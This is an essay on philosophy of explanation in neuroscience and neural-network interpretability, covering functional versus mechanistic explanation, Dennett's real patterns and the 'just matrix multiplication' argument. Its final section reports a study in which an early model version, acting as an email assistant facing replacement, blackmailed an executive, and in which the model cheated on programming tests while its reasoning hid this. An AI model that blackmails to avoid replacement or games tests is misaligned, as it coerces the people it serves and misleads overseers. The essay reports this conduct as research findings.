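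*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* argues instead that Piccinini and Craver need a premise about what functional analyses *are*, but their reasons only support a claim about what such analyses *should* be. Psychologists might do better to include more neural detail, but it doesn't follow that their present analyses are unfinished. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the dispute may really be about tasks. If what makes something a particular task does not depend on any mechanism, functional analysis is distinct from mechanistic explanation.

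Minsky and Papert's parity task supports both sides. The task's definition, "true if the number of black points is odd", does not refer to any machine, so it is hard to see it as a sketch of one. But one procedure for the task, "go through the points one at a time and flip a stored bit at each black one", requires a machine that can store a bit. The sketch view is therefore convincing for analyses that divide a task into steps, but much less so for a description of the task alone.

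### Explaining by the function computed

Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, defends explanations that identify a mathematical function and leave the parts for later. One of her examples is how people hold their eyes still. After moving their eyes, they can keep them in place for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness, where there is no image to guide them. According to a model by Sebastian Seung, a network in the brainstem receives brief signals about the eyes' velocity and keeps a running total, which amounts to integration:

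position now = starting position + ∫ velocity dt

If the eyes start at the centre, turn 10 degrees to the right and then 4 degrees back, the total is 6 degrees. The network keeps sending the signal for 6 degrees until the next movement.

Mathematicians understood integration long before anyone applied it to eyes. Once a researcher recognises that a system integrates, she can replace a list of inputs and outputs with a single rule and predict the output for movements nobody has tested. Egan adds that the function explains an ability only in a suitable environment. Marr thought that the visual system smooths the image and calculates how quickly brightness changes across it. This helps us see because sharp changes in brightness often mark the edges of objects in our world, which a neuroscientist would not discover by examining only the cells.

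David Kaplan, a mechanist whom Egan quotes, would not accept the integrator model as an explanation on these grounds alone. He thinks a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisation in the mechanism, and its mathematical dependencies correspond to causal relations among the parts. Without this requirement, he argues, we can't distinguish models of how a brain does something from models of how it could. Egan replies that the variables of a function are often inputs and outputs of the whole system, which is not one of its own components. Her examples seem to explain a great deal even though they fail Kaplan's test.

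Kaplan told Egan that only some of a model's variables need to correspond to components, which allows for partial explanations. Egan accepts that a system computes a function only if its physical states cause one another in a pattern that matches the function. They therefore agree that the integrator model is about causes, but disagree about whether it must also describe some of what happens between the input and the output.

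Multiple realisation favours Egan. The clock and the pizza are different procedures for adding modulo 59, and describing both as adding modulo 59 explains why networks using either give the same answers. A complete diagram of one network would not explain this agreement unless somebody noticed that the other network computes the same function. But only the procedure explains why a pizza network reduced to one circle fails on particular pairs of numbers.

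In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against treating human-level performance as evidence of human-like mechanisms, which they call the "ascription fallacy". Their target is Centaur, a Llama language model that researchers trained further on over ten million decisions by people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers offer it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. But on a standard decision task, language models with no special training on it predicted people's choices almost as well as Centaur after receiving information about the task's structure.

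This is a good objection to using Centaur as a theory of how people think, but it mostly does not apply to Egan's view. She does not claim that two systems computing the same function share a mechanism. Her explanations also depend on a function that people understand independently, such as integration. "Whatever a person would choose" is not such a function, so a network that computes it could predict people's choices very well and still leave them just as puzzling.

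### Are there explanations inside a network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that a network already contains explanations of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They argue that a network that generalises well to new examples must have picked up some structure in its training data, and that its internal steps use that structure to get from input to output. They call the ideal account of these steps the "ur-explanation". On this view, the explanation exists whether or not researchers find it, so a plausible story that fits the outputs may still be wrong.

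They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** the explanation is about the network itself, not the wider product around it.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, rather than to whatever makes an audience feel that they understand.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it gives the steps that lead from cause to effect.
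- **Falsifiable:** tests could show that it is wrong.

Their measure of success, explanatory faithfulness, compares the intermediate values an explanation predicts at each layer with the network's actual activations. Two explanations of the paper cutter's unit, that it adds its inputs and that it checks the buttons in turn, both predict every output correctly. But when both buttons are down, only the first predicts an intermediate total of 2, which the unit does produce.

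An exact copy of the network would match every activation but explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can exclude it because they also want explanations to compress what they explain, in a way that helps people understand it. That is reasonable, but it makes a good explanation depend on human minds as well as on what exists in the network. They acknowledge this dependence in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They say the whole project is intractable if the conjecture is false.

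It is harder to establish that there is only one explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique, and comparing activations rules out explanations that match only the outputs. It is less clear how comparing activations would help us choose between two readings of the same activations, such as the AND and OR readings that result from different thresholds for "on".

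### Whole systems and particular questions

Many tools for explaining AI deal with one decision at a time. LIME, for example, estimates which features of an input mattered most to a particular classification. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call this approach "divide and conquer" and think it cannot reveal how a system works as a whole. They recommend studying complex networks as biologists study organisms, with a coordinated programme of finding patterns, dividing functions, locating parts and experimenting on them.

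Their example is CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A tool that highlighted the label would show that it mattered, but not why. Researchers who investigated the network more broadly found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new cases.

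The example is a little less one-sided than Kästner and Crook suggest. Words in a photograph are often good clues to its caption, so someone who thought carefully about CLIP's training task might have suspected the weakness without looking inside. Whole-system research takes much more time and labour, as they acknowledge, and Google DeepMind's team has largely given up on complete accounts. Kästner and Crook can reply that nobody can test every input, so the extra work may be worth it for a network that scans for weapons at an airport. They do not ask for it in every case, since a music recommender can go wrong without hurting anyone.

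How much someone needs to know about a network depends on their question. Kästner and Crook, drawing partly on the philosopher Carlos Zednik, define a system as opaque to someone who lacks knowledge of the elements that matter for their purposes. The same network can therefore be opaque to a safety inspector and clear enough to a customer. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), argues that we explain phenomena, not systems. A request to explain a network is indefinite until it names a phenomenon, such as why the network called the apple a phone. Networks are completely transparent in one sense, because anyone with access can read every parameter, so if we still feel that we don't understand one, we must have some further question in mind.

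Thompson avoids making explanation a matter of taste by separating understanding from truth. A scientist's training and the tools of her time affect whether she can use a theory, but not whether an explanation is correct.

### Do mechanisms depend on our interests?

Mechanists also have reason to care which question is being asked, because a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. Craver's standard diagram of a mechanism, which Rabiza reproduces, shows a system S doing something, ψ, at the top, and below it the parts X₁, X₂ and so on, each with its own activity φ. Without the top line, there would be no way to decide which parts to draw.

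CLIP contains many mechanisms in this sense. The units that respond to both pictures and words are important for explaining why it called the apple a phone, but no more important than any others for explaining why it uses so much electricity. Its electricity use depends mostly on how many multiplications the chip performs and how often it moves numbers in and out of memory, and hardly at all on what the numbers are.

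Our interests therefore decide which phenomenon to explain and where the explanation stops. Rabiza says that practical considerations and the interests of the people involved set the lowest level of a mechanistic explanation, which is why nobody explains CLIP's mistake in terms of electrons. But our interests don't decide what happens when we switch off a unit. If two researchers agree on the phenomenon but disagree about whether a given part contributes to it, they can find out by experiment.

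The functional description can also change during research. Williams and colleagues argue that contrasting behavioural with mechanistic research is misleading, because unusual errors and patterns of breakdown help researchers choose between possible mechanisms. They also point out that a part at one level may have its own mechanism at the next level down, and that the lower level is no more real. So research roughly starts with function, but this does not make function more fundamental in any other sense.

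### "Just matrix multiplication"

A blunter view is that the lowest level is the only one that counts. People sometimes say that a neural network can't recognise, represent or reason because it is "just matrix multiplication". A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying a layer's activations by a table of weights gives all the weighted totals for the next layer at once. The argument seems to be:

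1. A neural network only multiplies matrices.
2. Multiplying matrices is not recognising, representing or reasoning.
3. So a neural network does not recognise, represent or reason.

The first premise is not quite true. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the general formula for a simple layered network, which for two layers is

f(x) = σ₂(W₂σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

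The Ws are matrices of weights, the bs are constants, and each σ is a non-linear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. Without such rules, extra layers would add nothing, because multiplying by W₁ and then by W₂ is the same as multiplying by the single matrix W₂W₁. The expression max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) computes exclusive-or when the inputs are 0 or 1. If we remove the non-linear rule, it becomes (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁), which is always 0.

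A sceptic can easily repair the premise by saying that networks only multiply matrices and apply simple rules, but "only" is ambiguous. It may mean that every step is simple arithmetic, which is true, or that no other description is true of the steps taken together. The conclusion requires the second reading, which the sceptic has not established. The second premise has the same gap. A spreadsheet can multiply matrices without recognising anything, but that does not rule out the possibility that some arrangement of such steps could amount to recognition.

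The same reasoning would imply that a pocket calculator doesn't add, because it only switches transistors, and that people don't reason, because their nerve cells only exchange chemicals and electrical signals. A sceptic might answer that brains have something that networks lack, such as consciousness or a living body. That may be right, but the sceptic would then have to defend the importance of that difference, and the argument would no longer depend on matrix multiplication. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place matrix multiplication at Marr's implementation level, and claims about recognition belong to the levels above it.

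We still need some way to tell a true higher-level description from a fanciful one. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes a test based on compression. Listing the dots in a picture of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits. If the dots form alternating black and white bars, a short rule can replace the list. If nine dots break the rule, we can add their positions at about 10 bits each and still use far fewer than 900 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

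His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell is off. A "glider" is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The cells don't move, but anyone who knows about gliders can predict where a glider will be without calculating the state of every cell.

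One could even build a chess-playing computer in the Game of Life, though it would be gigantic. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells or by looking for a good chess move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it is so much faster that it may be the only practical one. Each step is just cells switching on and off, but that gives no reason to doubt that the configuration plays chess.

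Dennett also argues that such patterns have causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" should attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it. Changing what passers-by take the sign to mean will affect the size of the crowd more than changing its lettering, so meaning is the right level for explaining the crowd's size.

Dennett's standard for calling a pattern real may seem too easy to meet, because he accepts that two observers could describe the same person's beliefs differently, each predict her behaviour well, and disagree about an important case, with no deeper fact to settle who was right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held instead that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. Dennett replies that many small processes can produce orderly behaviour without any inner copy of the order, just as the shape of a bird's wing fits the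 laws of aerodynamics although the bird contains no statement of them.

For networks, the answer depends on which verb the sceptic refuses to apply. "It recognises faces" may need little more than the network responding reliably to new pictures. "It represents faces" is a claim about an internal state, so behaviour alone is not enough to support it. "It reasons" suggests a series of intermediate steps, which researchers can look for, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they found a 9 inside a calculation whose output was 27. The matrix argument fails for all three verbs, but that doesn't show that any particular network does these things.

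Freeborn uses Dennett's idea to argue that a network can be a curve fitter and still understand something. In one example, a network with about 700 adjustable numbers learned the approximate shape of a curved surface from 262,144 sample points, so it could not have simply stored the points. He counts a network as understanding a property if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to its subject and supports reliable predictions. He calls this notion deliberately thin, and a sceptic may fairly say that she doubted a different kind of understanding. Freeborn also thinks that networks' understanding is usually "fractured", made of locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles.

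### Naming a state by its role

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, combine functional and mechanistic description in a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without using the emotion's name. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. For "desperate", for example, they calculated

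vector for "desperate" = average activation for the desperate stories − average across all emotions

and removed components that were also prominent in unemotional text. The result is a direction in the model's activations.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when a user who reported feeling great claimed to have taken 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol rather than 1,000 mg. The vectors also predicted which of two activities the model would choose, and adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made the model more likely to choose it.

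To test whether the vectors affect more serious behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues used a scenario in which the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, reports that an early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of trials across a set of such scenarios. The researchers then added or subtracted vectors at a strength of 0.05 (5 per cent of the typical size of the activations).

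| Change to the activations | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |

On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when "desperate" was strongly subtracted and about 70 per cent of the time when it was strongly added. In one example, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation while it cheated.

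Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" because of the role they play. Circumstances that would make a person desperate activate the vector, which then makes the model act more as a desperate person might. The researchers relied on emotion labels from the start, because they found the vectors by comparing stories sorted by emotion. They then intervened on the vectors to test their effects. Piccinini and Craver could reasonably call the result a sketch, because it omits the steps between the vector and the threatening email. It still supports prediction and control, which is much of what Egan wants from an explanation.

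The vectors' everyday names do not fully predict their effects. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding more made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether the mood is good or bad.

The model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever shapes that character also shapes what the model does. This is a good answer to the objection that the model is just simulating a character. Sofroniew and colleagues do agree that the vectors probably come from learning to predict how people in texts behave, and that they apply to the user and to fictional characters as well as to the assistant. The answer doesn't require the model to feel anything, and the study leaves open whether it does.

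The vectors' activity also differs from human emotions in how long it lasts. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one character and did not find a convincing one, though the model might store it in a form their method missed. An active "desperate" vector is therefore evidence about what the model is likely to do next, but it doesn't show that the model has been in a desperate mood throughout the conversation.
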